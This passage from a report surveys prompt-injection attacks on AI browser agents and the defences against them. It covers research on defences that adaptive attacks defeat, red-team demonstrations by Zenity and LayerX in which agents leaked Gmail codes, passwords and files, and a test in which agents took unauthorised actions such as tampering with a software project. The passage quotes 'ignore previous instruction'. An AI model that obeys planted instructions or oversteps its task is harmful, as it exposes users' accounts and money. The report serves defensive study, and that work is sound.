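An example in the same post shows the limits of that last suggestion. OpenAI had built an automated attacker to search for weaknesses, and one of its successful attacks began with a malicious email in the user's inbox. The user made a narrow request, asking the agent only to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. The updated agent detected the attack, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, but a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks overall.

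### How the advice reached the public

Gartner and the NCSC had written for professionals, and journalists, bloggers and security companies adapted their advice for everyone else. Thurrott, a site that covers Microsoft and personal technology, acknowledged that Gartner was addressing businesses but thought individuals should heed the warning too, because they would have to give these browsers access to accounts full of personal information and a phishing site could fool the agent. It concluded that "sitting this one out" might be best for now.

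The blogger Jim Nielsen had already told his readers to avoid AI browsers unless they wanted to take part in a global security experiment, while admitting he was no security expert. He then cited Gartner in support in *Leading Global Research and Advisory Firm Recommends Against Using AI Browsers*, but he had read only press coverage of its report because Gartner charges for access.

Malwarebytes, which sells security software, noted that the NCSC's advice was for developers and wrote its own for users, telling them not to let agents handle large financial transactions or delete files. After OpenAI's December post, Fox News published a column with seven steps. These included not connecting an AI browser to a main email account, cloud storage or payment methods unless there was a clear reason to, and requiring confirmation for every sensitive action. Fox News also told readers to wait until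 the technology matured.

Tom's Guide's *AI browsers can be tricked into stealing your data* advised readers to treat an AI browser like a public computer, typing in nothing they wouldn't want a stranger to see, and to use a traditional browser for purchases and sensitive accounts. *General AI security for everyday users*, from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a public body, told people to keep passwords, bank details and private medical information out of AI tools. It also explained that prompt injection matters most when a tool is connected to files or other software.

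Some consumer advice was general security guidance with little bearing on the attacks of 2025. Tom's Guide suggested a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, but none of the attacks relied on that address. It also recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code. But in a logged-in session the user has already passed that check, and in the Reddit attack the agent collected the code from the user's email.

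Fox News recommended antivirus software and a password manager, and promoted its own picks. Antivirus software might have caught the download behind Guardio's fake captcha, but it would have had nothing to detect when an agent opened an inbox with the owner's login. Password managers are more useful against phishing because many won't fill in a password on an unfamiliar site, which might have alerted the user on the fake Wells Fargo page.

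### Changes during 2026

The NCSC's advice became more specific in 2026 but was still for organisations. In May it joined agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand in publishing the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). TechInformed reports that the agencies told organisations to start with low-risk tasks and not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. They also suggested looking for a simpler solution first. A company might be able to drop a tedious process instead of automating it.

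The NCSC summarised this guidance in a blog post. According to DIGIT, the strictest advice is that organisations should not deploy any agent whose behaviour they can't understand, monitor and contain. Few private users could meet that standard with an AI browser, because they can watch the screen but have little way of knowing why the agent clicked on something or what else it had read.

On 20 August the NCSC published interim advice while it works on formal guidance. The NCSC urged organisations to use human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing (running an agent in a closed environment to limit the damage it can do), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The immediate reason was a series of incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* describes a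 government-backed assessment in July that found 19 cases, across 10 test runs, of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed attempt to tamper with an open-source software project.

The NCSC's concern had widened since December, when David C wrote about outsiders who mislead a model. Its August advice also responded to agents that exceeded their instructions. The remedy is much the same in both cases, because limiting an agent's access limits the harm it can do, whatever the cause. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, the NCSC wrote the August post for people who design and run systems in organisations of all sizes. Someone with an AI browser at home would have to work out which parts applied to them.

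Gartner does not appear to have withdrawn its recommendation. In February 2026, it published a market guide to secure enterprise browsers, which a company's security staff control centrally. The guide is compatible with a ban on AI browsers that staff choose for themselves. Clients' enquiries about secure enterprise browsers roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, according to an extract published by Palo Alto Networks.

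OpenAI has since marked its July 2025 launch announcement as outdated and now directs readers to newer products. The label covers the whole page, so it doesn't show whether the company has changed its safety advice, including its advice on connectors and confirmations.

### Four kinds of advice

Most of this guidance comes down to four actions, some of which would have protected users much better than others from the attacks shown in 2025.

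| Advice | Who gave it | What it would have prevented | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not install or use an AI browser | Gartner, for companies; Thurrott and Nielsen, for individuals | every attack that needed the browser's agent | nothing |
| Use the agent logged out | OpenAI | theft from inboxes and account pages | search, compare and recommend |
| Keep it away from bank, email and health accounts | Tom's Guide, Fox News and, in more general terms, Altman | theft from those accounts | errands in less important accounts |
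| Approve each important step | OpenAI and Fox News | harmful steps that trigger a request and look wrong to the user | most errands, with the user present |

Avoiding AI browsers gives the most complete protection, but the forged request that LayerX used to alter ChatGPT's memory, described in the previous section, worked in any browser. Avoiding them is also getting harder. Thurrott points out that Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows, is an AI browser under Gartner's definition, and that Google was adding similar abilities to Chrome. Many people will end up with an AI browser without installing one, and for them the practical advice is to leave the agent switched off.

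The 2025 findings do not prove that everyone needed to avoid AI browsers. Researchers had shown that the attacks were possible, but they had published no reliable success rates and identified no victims. The case for abstaining rested as much on how little people would lose as on the risk. Thurrott thought that no current AI browser automated tasks well, and Willison compared Atlas's agent to someone using a mouse for the first time. Most people lost little by waiting in late 2025, but waiting means giving up more as the products improve, even if the risk stays the same.

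The evidence more directly supports the advice to use logged-out mode. Brave's attacks on Comet and Fellou took data from pages the agent could reach only because the user had signed in. Logging out would not have been enough against CometJacking, which drew on the assistant's memory and connected services, so a user would also have needed to disconnect those. It also might not have protected the saved card details Comet used to pay at the fake Walmart shop, because a browser can store those without any login to a shop.

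A logged-out agent can still do the research for the coffee grinder errand. It can search several shops, read the reviews and make a shortlist, and the user then signs in and pays. A planted review might push a bad grinder to the top of the list, but the user would see the choice before spending money. The agent could not look for a discount code in the user's webmail or check their past orders. Someone who mainly dislikes typing in addresses and going through checkouts would still have to do both.

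The advice to protect email has more support in the findings than the advice about any other type of account. The attacker got the login code from the user's email in the Reddit attack, and email was also the target in the Fellou attack and one version of CometJacking. Many services send password resets by email, so an attacker who can read someone's email may be able to get into many of their other accounts. None of these demonstrations took money from a bank account or records from a health service. The reason to keep agents out of those accounts is that the possible loss is large and an agent follows a planted instruction in much the same way wherever it is logged in.

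Tom's Guide suggests using a second browser, which is a practical way to keep accounts separate because each browser stores its own login cookies. This works only if the user doesn't copy every saved password into the AI browser, which Chalhoub said was easy to do. Keeping accounts separate also rules out many of the errands people might want help with. Shops, airlines and restaurants send confirmations by email, so an agent that cannot open the inbox will often have to stop and ask the user for information.

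Approving each step preserves the most usefulness but has the weakest support. It works best when the harmful action is plainly unrelated to the user's task. A user who had asked for an out-of-office message would probably notice if the agent asked to send a resignation letter. OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask before sending an email, but in its account of the resignation-letter attack, it doesn't mention whether the agent asked. In July, the company said it had trained the model to ask for approval. If asking depends on the model's judgement, an attack that misleads the model might also stop it from asking.

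Other harmful steps would look normal. A user who asked for an Apple Watch expects to approve buying one, and the approval request alone wouldn't reveal that the shop was fake. In the screenshot attack, the agent leaked an email address by opening a link. OpenAI gives purchases and emails as examples of actions that need approval, and a browser that asked before opening every link would be exhausting to use.

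Constant supervision would catch more, but it takes up the time the agent is supposed to save. OpenAI told reporters that typical tasks took ChatGPT agent 10 or 15 minutes. Isa Fulford, who led research on the product, had it order a large number of cupcakes with very specific requirements, which took about an hour. She told Wired, according to PC Gamer, that this was easier than doing it herself "because I didn't want to do it", but she would have lost much of that benefit if she had needed to watch the agent for the whole hour.

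## The defences built since late 2025 and how well they hold

In Brave's report on the Reddit attack, Chaikin and Sahib made four proposals. They wanted browsers to keep the user's instructions separate from page content when sending both to the model, and to check each action the model proposes against the user's request. They also wanted browsers to ask the user before any sensitive step, such as sending an email, and to isolate agent browsing from ordinary browsing so that nobody could start an agent by accident.

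That last proposal was probably the simplest way to stop the attack on Comet. Chaikin and Sahib questioned whether a browser needs access to the user's email to summarise a Reddit discussion, and it doesn't. If the summarise button calls a model that can't click or open pages, a planted comment can spoil the summary but can't make the model fetch a login code. OpenAI's logged-out mode similarly limits what the agent can do throughout a task. Neither restriction helps someone who wants the agent to act inside an account, which is the harder case that most later defences try to solve.

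### Defences that depend on spotting the attack

Developers have several ways to help a model tell the user's text from a stranger's. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for example with special symbols, and tells the model not to obey instructions inside it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to refocus the model on it. Developers can also train the model on examples of planted instructions so that it learns to ignore them, or add a detector, a separate program that inspects the page or a screenshot and stops the agent if it finds something suspicious.

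Many of these defences did very well in their inventors' published tests, but those tests often used a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can change the attack to get past a defence, which is called an adaptive attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

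Nasr and colleagues automated their attacks with a program that repeatedly writes a candidate text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write a better candidate. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. The automated attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The researchers also held an online competition with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

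The lead researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so these poor results for defences did not come only from companies that sell protection. The findings are limited, though, because some of the 12 defences were meant to stop users from extracting harmful information, which is a different problem from malicious instructions planted in a web page. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard that would be. A defence that turns a minute's work into a day's work may still deter a petty criminal, but the researchers argue that nobody should call it secure, since anyone can rent a day of computing.

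OpenAI runs this kind of search itself with an automated attacker, which found the resignation-letter attack on Atlas. OpenAI can then update the agent before an outsider tries the same attack. The approach makes sense, but it protects best against the kinds of attack that the automated attacker is good at finding.

### Pop-ups that ask for something ordinary

AgentDojo's agents use named tools such as "send email", whereas an AI browser looks at pages and clicks. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive attacks on agents that work this second way. They put pop-ups on copies of pages from ten real websites, including Amazon, Walmart and Booking. Each pop-up made an everyday request, such as signing in again because a session had expired. Its button led to a fake login page, a file download or a page asking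 for permission, and the agent's screenshot did not show the destination.

The agent had a harmless task, such as finding the lowest price for a 55-inch television. The attack counted as a success only if the agent finished the harmful step, such as typing into the fake login page, before any defence raised an alarm. For each page and defence, the adaptive attacker had up to ten tries to improve the pop-up using the defence's feedback.

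The researchers tested one kind of agent that sees only screenshots and another that also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. The table gives attack success rates for some of the defences.

| Defence | Screenshot and page list: fixed attack | Screenshot and page list: adaptive attack | Screenshot only: fixed attack | Screenshot only: adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not tested | 92.0% | not tested |
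| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, a checker of actions | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense, worked examples in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Across all 21 combinations of agent and defence, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time. This average is a poor measure of the effect of adapting, because 16 of the combinations already failed at least 87% of the time against the fixed pop-ups. SnapGuard shows the effect much better, because it looked like a strong defence when tested only on fixed attacks. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on how visually complex the screenshot was, which the attacker could get past by changing the look of the page.

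The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Most of the pop-ups worked on it when it had no defence. A stronger model might well have done better, so these rates do not describe Atlas or Claude in Chrome. But the attacker used the same small model to rewrite its pop-ups, so the attack did not need a powerful model. Pages that had worked on Qwen also worked unchanged on two other open models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an attack on one agent and use it against another that they can't test.

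Several of the same defences had cut the attacks' success to nearly zero on an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the malicious task. They did much worse when the pop-up asked for something a real website might ask for. A sign-in request contains no strange wording to detect, and the user might want the agent to sign in.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The new version stopped every attack from that fixed set of pages, but it also flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 38.9% for the other, up from 1.1% for both. The published comparison does not include tests of the retrained detector against new adaptive attacks. An agent that stops at most pop-ups would be tiresome to use, and many users would probably turn the detector off.

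DeAction is similar to Brave's second proposal because it compares each proposed action with the user's task. It stopped some attacks, mainly when a pop-up asked for something unrelated to the task, such as permission to send notifications. It also raised alarms on harmless pages in 43 of 60 runs with one agent and 5 of 60 with the other. Zhang and colleagues had replaced DeAction's original model with the small Qwen model, which may have made its checks less accurate. DeAction also uses the same screenshot as the agent, so the same pop-up can mislead both.

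### The software around the model

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate test, WebTrap Farm, that included two companies' own agents. The "harness" is the software that shows pages to the model and carries out its decisions. Wu and colleagues paired each attack with a harmless version of the same task. They excluded results where an agent resisted the attack but also failed the harmless version, because an agent that can't do the task can look safe.

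In the prompt injection tasks, attacks succeeded 16.67% of the time against Claude Computer Use, running the small model Haiku 4.5, and 14.29% of the time against Gemini Computer Use, running Gemini 3.7 Flash. On pages with deceptive designs, such as misleading pop-ups and default selections, the rates were 22.12% and 25.51%. The attacks came from earlier research and did not adapt to either agent. The rates don't measure how vulnerable the consumer products, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome, are, because the test used different products and did not use either company's strongest model. They also aren't comparable with the 92% in the pop-up test, because the tasks, models and attackers all differ.

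Wu and colleagues also ran the same models in different open-source harnesses. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a harness called Agent-E resisted 83.79% of attacks of all types, while Skyvern 2.0 resisted only 42.89%. Skyvern 2.0 was the best of the six harnesses at completing tasks, with a rate of 85.25%, compared with 61.33% for Agent-E. The abilities that help an agent complete a user's tasks may also help it carry out an attacker's instructions. Because resistance depends on the harness as well as the model, a company that publishes a success rate for the model alone has not shown how safe its browser is.

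Some pages in the test contained no planted instruction or deceptive text. One was a course-selection form with an unrelated credit card field, which an agent might fill in because it looked like part of the form. An agent using a harness called SeeAct took the unsafe action in 50.00% of such prompt injection tasks, compared with 49.37% of those with explicit attack text. Wu and colleagues suggest that wording such as "ignore previous instruction" sometimes makes the model more cautious, while an innocent-looking field does not. Training a model to recognise planted instructions would do little to prevent this kind of failure.

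### Limits outside the agent's judgement

A browser can also restrict an agent so that a fooled model can do less damage. Google published such a design for Chrome in December 2025. According to *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), a second model in this design checks each action without seeing any web content. A planted instruction therefore can't reach this model directly, whereas it could reach DeAction. Chrome also limits the agent to data from sites relevant to the task and hides frames from unrelated sites.

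The limit on sites would help if an attacker used a page about coffee to try to send the agent to the user's bank. It would help less when a task needs two sites, such as finding a discount code in the user's webmail and using it at a shop. An attacker could plant a review on the shop's page with instructions to paste the user's latest emails into the shop's question box. Both sites are permitted, so the checker would have to stop the transfer. Hiding frames from other sites would not remove the review, because it is on the shop's own page.

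Like reviews, scripts from advertisers and other outside companies are a problem for a rule based on sites. Many pages run these scripts, and the browser treats whatever they write into the page as the site's own. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, examined 1,270 real pages and found that the browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Chrome's rule for hiding frames would let such content through.

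A checker that sees no web content also has trouble judging clicks, because the effect of a click depends on the page. Villa and Tan (2026) point out in *Prismata* that the same command to click an item might complete a purchase, reply to a review or open an advertisement. The defence therefore needs information about the page, but the page can also contain text written by an attacker. Villa and Tan published a way around this problem in July 2026, as did Nikolić and colleagues.

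### The coffee grinder errand with the reviews covered

Untrusted content masking, a method from Nikolić and colleagues, hides text written by strangers before the agent sees the page. If the user again asks for a coffee grinder under £60, the software replaces each review and advertisement on the shop's page with a labelled blank, such as "user comment". The agent still sees the menus, prices and buttons, so it can search, filter by price and open a product.

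To find out what buyers thought, the agent has to query a second, isolated model about one review at a time. That model reads the review but can answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a set list. For example, the agent might check whether the reviewer reported that the grinder broke, and get back "no". If the review contains an instruction for shopping assistants to add a five-year warranty, the second model may treat it as legitimate, but it can't pass the instruction to the agent, which continues to the checkout without it.

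This guarantees, under certain conditions, that text in a covered area cannot give the agent a new instruction, however cleverly the attacker writes it. The text can still produce a false answer. A planted review might make the second model report that a bad grinder is excellent, and the agent might buy it. The second model reads each review separately, so one review can't change how it reads the rest, and an attacker would need to plant many to shift an average. A single false answer does more harm when the agent must choose one item from listings written by strangers, such as private sellers' listings for second-hand grinders.

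This guarantee prevents the agent from reading freely. The agent can't know the letters and numbers of an emailed discount code in advance, so the second model isn't allowed to pass the code on. The agent could count the emails from a shop but not explain what they said. It also couldn't summarise a Reddit thread, the harmless request in Brave's first attack, because the thread consists entirely of strangers' text. Nikolić and colleagues suggest letting the second model return text if the user reads and approves it first, but the safety of these tasks then depends on the user.

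Agents can still complete many other tasks with the covers in place. The researchers built ten websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service, and set ten tasks on each. Half the tasks required information from covered areas. Three commercial models completed about as many tasks with the covers as without them. The median cost per task rose by between 5% and 84%, although about 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent had less clutter to look through. On GitLab, a real platform for software projects, the agents failed some tasks that needed free text until the researchers allowed the approval step.

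In a separate test, none of the strengthened versions of known attacks got past the covers. This is consistent with the guarantee, but the guarantee follows from the design and holds only if the design's assumptions are true.

The method assumes that the site's owner is honest, so it would not have helped at Guardio's fake Walmart, where the scammer owned the site. It also assumes that somebody has correctly marked which parts of each page strangers can write. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to do this by hand, and they hope that owners will add the labels themselves. OpenAI already asks site owners to add descriptive tags that help Atlas navigate pages. But a shop has less reason to label its reviews as dangerous than to help an agent find the "buy" button.

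The researchers also had a model guess the labels from the page's structure, with all the text removed. It missed no untrusted areas on Reddit, but such misses made up 5.8% of the groups of page elements compared on Booking and 8.5% on GitLab. Iqbal notes that even a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate under masking from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence that relies only on prompt wording.

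### The same errand with most buttons switched off

Prismata, a system by Villa and Tan, needs no help from the site's owner. It restricts both what the agent reads and what it can click. One model is given only the user's request and selects the kinds of content the task needs. If the user asks for a well-reviewed grinder, it might keep the reviews and remove the advertisements. Prismata then works down through the page's structure, labelling each part by who wrote it before reading its contents. A heading such as "Reviews" is enough to label everything beneath it as written by strangers, which means the agent may read it but not click on it.

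Another model evaluates each button separately. It receives only the button's own text and the parts of the page that enclose it, so a planted review elsewhere on the page can't influence the result. If the model classifies the account settings button as irrelevant to buying a grinder, Prismata disables it. Ordinary code then blocks any click on a disabled item, even if the agent has been tricked into attempting one.

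Masking would hide the sentence in the warranty review from the agent. Prismata may let the agent read it, because the user asked for good reviews, and would then rely on having disabled the button that adds a warranty. A model has to determine whether the task needs that button, which isn't obvious at a checkout. Villa and Tan acknowledge that Prismata doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as fake reviews that promote one product over another.

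Villa and Tan examined more than 90,000 pieces of strangers' text on real pages to find out how often an attacker could reach the model that judges buttons. Only 1.2% enclosed something the agent could click or fill in, and most of those came after a heading or similar clue that showed a stranger had written them. That left about 0.1% of all the pieces with no such clue. This supports the basic idea behind the defence, although language models did much of the labelling.

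In the main test of Prismata, three types of malicious pop-up appeared while an agent worked on simulated websites. Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. It also withstood adaptive versions of the attacks on 20 tasks, but that is too few to establish a rate near zero. Without any attack, Prismata lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise do. Because the agent failed about 70% of its tasks even without Prismata, this result is a poor guide to how much a better agent would lose.

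Prismata sends many extra requests to models. Across 20 tasks, the total time for all requests rose from about 1,650 seconds to about 4,130. Many requests ran at the same time, so the user would not wait the full extra time. The bill rose only from $1.11 to $1.62.

Prismata has two gaps that matter for the attacks of 2025. It handles only text, so it would not have covered Brave's example of faint writing in a screenshot. It is also unclear how Prismata treats navigation. Villa and Tan argue that nothing can get around the blocked buttons, but they assume that every action targets an item on the page, and they also list navigation actions that do not. The screenshot attack on Comet sent its data out through navigation.

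Iqbal's own system, INTACT, goes further by showing the model only one page element at a time, so text in an advertisement can't influence the model's decision about the checkout button. INTACT also asks the user before the agent acts on anything from a third party. On 1,091 real pages with added attacks, 73.1% of the attacks got past a conventional planner, while 12.8% reached the point where INTACT would ask for consent and would still need the user to agree. Isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

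### What people catch when they watch

Masking, INTACT and Brave's third proposal all leave something for the user to decide. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how well people make such decisions when using Operator. Their test websites contained dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item slipped into the basket, rather than prompt injections. The person watching has much the same job in both cases, which is to notice that the agent is about to do something the user wouldn't want.

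Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip to show that they disagreed with the agent. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulation.

In 10 of the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation more often when watching Operator than when working alone. They avoided it less often in two tasks, and in the other four everyone avoided it under both conditions. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, which is correct only if the four ties count as improvements.

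Despite the average improvement, people did worst on the five tasks where an approval step matters most. In an earlier phase, when Operator did the 16 tasks without a person watching, these were the five in which it stopped to ask for confirmation.

| Manipulation | Avoided it working alone | Avoided it watching Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Settings already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded choices | 45.5% | 81.8% |
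| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Unnecessary account registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

In the other 11 tasks, at least nine in ten people avoided the manipulation while watching the agent. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so the drop for account registration could be due to one or two people, but the pattern across the five tasks is hard to dismiss. An agent can stop at the right moment and still get the wrong answer from the user, because the user finds the same page confusing.

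Part of the improvement came from people ending a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished. Participants also noticed less of the page when watching Operator than when working alone. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of cases when watching, compared with 59% alone, and several looked only at the product Operator had picked. Thirteen said they had to guess why it had made a choice.

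Participants were probably more attentive than usual, because they knew they were in an experiment and had only one short recording to watch at a time. Someone at home who has already approved 30 harmless requests that week may look less closely at the next one. But the personal details in the study were fictional, and people may take more care with their own money.

Participants were mostly happy to let the agent fill in forms and search settings, but they wanted to make purchases and other important choices themselves. One asked for the three best options before the agent did anything. Tang and colleagues recommend that a confirmation request show what the agent looked at, which alternatives it considered and anything suspicious it found. In the coffee grinder example, a request that listed everything in the basket would give the user a good chance of spotting the extra warranty, but it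 would not expose a fake shop.

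## What testers and criminals did to AI browsers in 2026

Several research teams in 2026 attacked AI browsers that people can install, rather than research agents on simulated websites. Early in the year, Roesner and Kohlbrenner compared seven browsers and found that Atlas, Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Claude in Chrome met the conditions that would let one website steal another's data through the agent. They carried out the theft on Atlas.

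### Seven browsers and one working attack

The attack on Atlas used a page that displayed a second site inside a frame. When the user asked the agent to summarise the page, the agent followed instructions planted in it to include the framed site's contents and enter the summary in a form. The form then automatically sent the summary to the attacker. The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on the page from reading the framed site's contents.

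The framed site can protect itself from this version by refusing to appear in frames, but that doesn't help when a malicious advertisement in the frame attacks the page around it. The University of Washington compares this to an advertisement on an email site that takes information from the user's messages.

An agent's memory could allow a delayed attack. Roesner noticed that some agents mixed information from different sites, probably because they were condensing their notes. A Reddit post could contain an instruction to publish the user's bank number on the next visit to Reddit. The agent may ignore the instruction at first but later find it in its own memory, attributed to a different source, and the safeguards may not catch it there.

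The browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Firefox AI Mode, which could do the least, carried the least risk. Seven products are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because an agent that cannot type into a form cannot submit stolen text through one. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised particular caution with Claude in Chrome, which can run its own code inside web pages. Kohlbrenner told the university's news office that browser agents "aren't ready for the public". Gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the research, and Microsoft's Edge was among the safer products, but the team published its test pages and prompts, so other researchers can check that result.

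The researchers gave every maker more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, while Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. OpenAI declined the report because the researchers had no end-to-end prompt injection attack, and Perplexity declined it, apparently for the same reason. This is hard to reconcile with the published attack on Atlas, unless the researchers finished it after sending their report or OpenAI didn't count an attack on test pages.

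In their work on the same-origin policy, Wang and colleagues also found that AI browsers frequently carried data between sites, whether or not an attacker was involved. They added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, and report that it enforced the policy with little loss of speed or usefulness. The Washington team saw no clear way to fix the problem without giving up some of the browsers' abilities. SOPGuard is a reason to think they were too pessimistic, although the evidence comes from its inventors.

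### Zenity's attacks on five products

In the Washington tests, Claude, Comet and Gemini had declined a deliberately naive instruction. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, wrote more persuasive instructions that worked on all three, as well as on Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Its co-founder Michael Bargury and researcher Stav Cohen presented the results on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The table draws on Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* and a conference report by SC Media, a security trade publication.

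| Product | What Zenity made the agent do | What the maker did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | copy the user's Gmail, share their whole Google Drive, take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts | classed the reports as "informative"; no patch by August |
| Atlas | send phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp, order goods on Amazon for the attacker | acknowledged the report in January; no patch by August |
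| Comet | read files on the computer, take over a password manager account, give the attacker control of the machine | blocked access to files, though Zenity got around the block twice |
| Copilot in Edge | leak the browsing history, corrupt a database on the computer | did not patch everything |
| Gemini in Chrome | delete the user's rented servers, give the attacker control of the machine | patched everything Zenity reported |

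Zenity calls these attacks "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open a malicious link or approve anything. The victim only has to use the agent for an ordinary task. The Claude user asked for a summary of recent emails, one of which contained invisible instructions. The Comet user asked the agent to accept a calendar invitation. The Atlas user wanted to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X, and a stranger's comment under the post sent the agent to a malicious page.

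The attack on Claude repeated the most damaging step of Brave's Reddit attack a year earlier. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker triggered a sign-in or password reset, and the agent watched Gmail for the code and passed it to the attacker. Zenity adds that the attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting. Users who chose that setting for safety had less protection than they probably thought.

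On Amazon, Atlas could not click the final purchase button, so it asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. A defence that disables dangerous buttons, as Prismata does, would also have to identify chat boxes that can be used to make purchases.

Perplexity's repair to Comet had a similar gap. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) reported in March that Perplexity had dealt with the problem before Zenity made it public. But Zenity then reached the files again twice by writing their addresses in forms that the new filter didn't recognise. Bargury argued at Black Hat for "hard" limits in code over "soft" instructions that a clever model can get around. Perplexity's limit was hard, but it failed because it blocked particular addresses and left the agent able to open files. SC Media reported in August that Perplexity had since fixed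 the flaw that let a calendar invitation take over a whole PC in about five seconds in the demonstration on stage.

SC Media thought Gemini was the only product that did well. Zenity could not make it interfere with the user's local files, and got it to open a malicious address only by supplying the address in pieces for it to reassemble. Google was also the only maker to patch every reported flaw, and it paid Zenity a $1,000 reward. Chrome restricts an agent to sites relevant to its task, which may explain some of Gemini's resistance, but the published accounts include no test of this.

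Gemini does worse in Zenity's own summary, which describes the agent handing over control of a computer through Jupyter, a programming tool running on it, and deleting servers in an Amazon Web Services account. These failures are serious for a software developer, but most households have neither Jupyter nor rented servers. For them, the theft of a Gmail inbox through Claude is more relevant.

The results for Edge are harder to reconcile with the Washington study, in which Copilot could not act on a page. In Zenity's demonstration, Copilot damaged a database through a page on the user's own machine. Microsoft may have added abilities in the meantime, or Zenity may have used a mode the Washington team did not test. Either way, a ranking of these products by their permissions can go out of date within months.

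Some of the makers told Zenity that the behaviour was intended and did not need fixing, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. In *PleaseFix*, the summary of a conference talk, Bargury (2026) also calls the weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities", but he disagrees with those companies about whether anyone should sell the agents.

Zenity had a strong interest in dramatic results. It announced $125 million in new funding the same week, and its review of the conference ends by inviting readers to book a demo. The published summaries, like the demonstrations of 2025, describe attacks that worked but don't give a success rate.

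### Rogue extensions and a fake game

In May, LayerX disclosed a flaw in Claude in Chrome that let any other extension, even one with no special permissions, give Claude orders as if it were the user. According to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*, LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April and Anthropic added new approval steps on 6 May, but LayerX could still get around them in some situations. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) still warned consumers about the flaw in mid-July, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has since described it as closed.

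The same body lists another flaw in the extension, ShadowPrompt, which became public in March and has also been fixed. It let any website send Claude instructions that appeared to come from the user, putting three million users at risk. The attack combined two ordinary weaknesses that were harmless on their own. The extension trusted every address ending in claude.ai, and one of those addresses hosted a faulty captcha made by another company.

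A demonstration in September showed that other assistants had a weakness similar to the one LayerX found. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, describes how Gal Weizman of Forever Security used one malicious extension to control the assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. The victim must already have installed the extension, as in the SquareX attack that Perplexity dismissed in November 2025. Weizman earned more than $20,000 in rewards from browser makers, and Google and Microsoft issued patches.

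LayerX also got agents to steal their users' credentials by presenting the theft as the next level of a puzzle game. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* reports that this worked on all six agents LayerX tried, including Atlas, Comet and Claude, and that most were still vulnerable when LayerX published. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* attributes this to the agents' assumption that their surroundings are real, because their safety limits stopped working once a page led them to drop that assumption.

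### What criminals put on web pages

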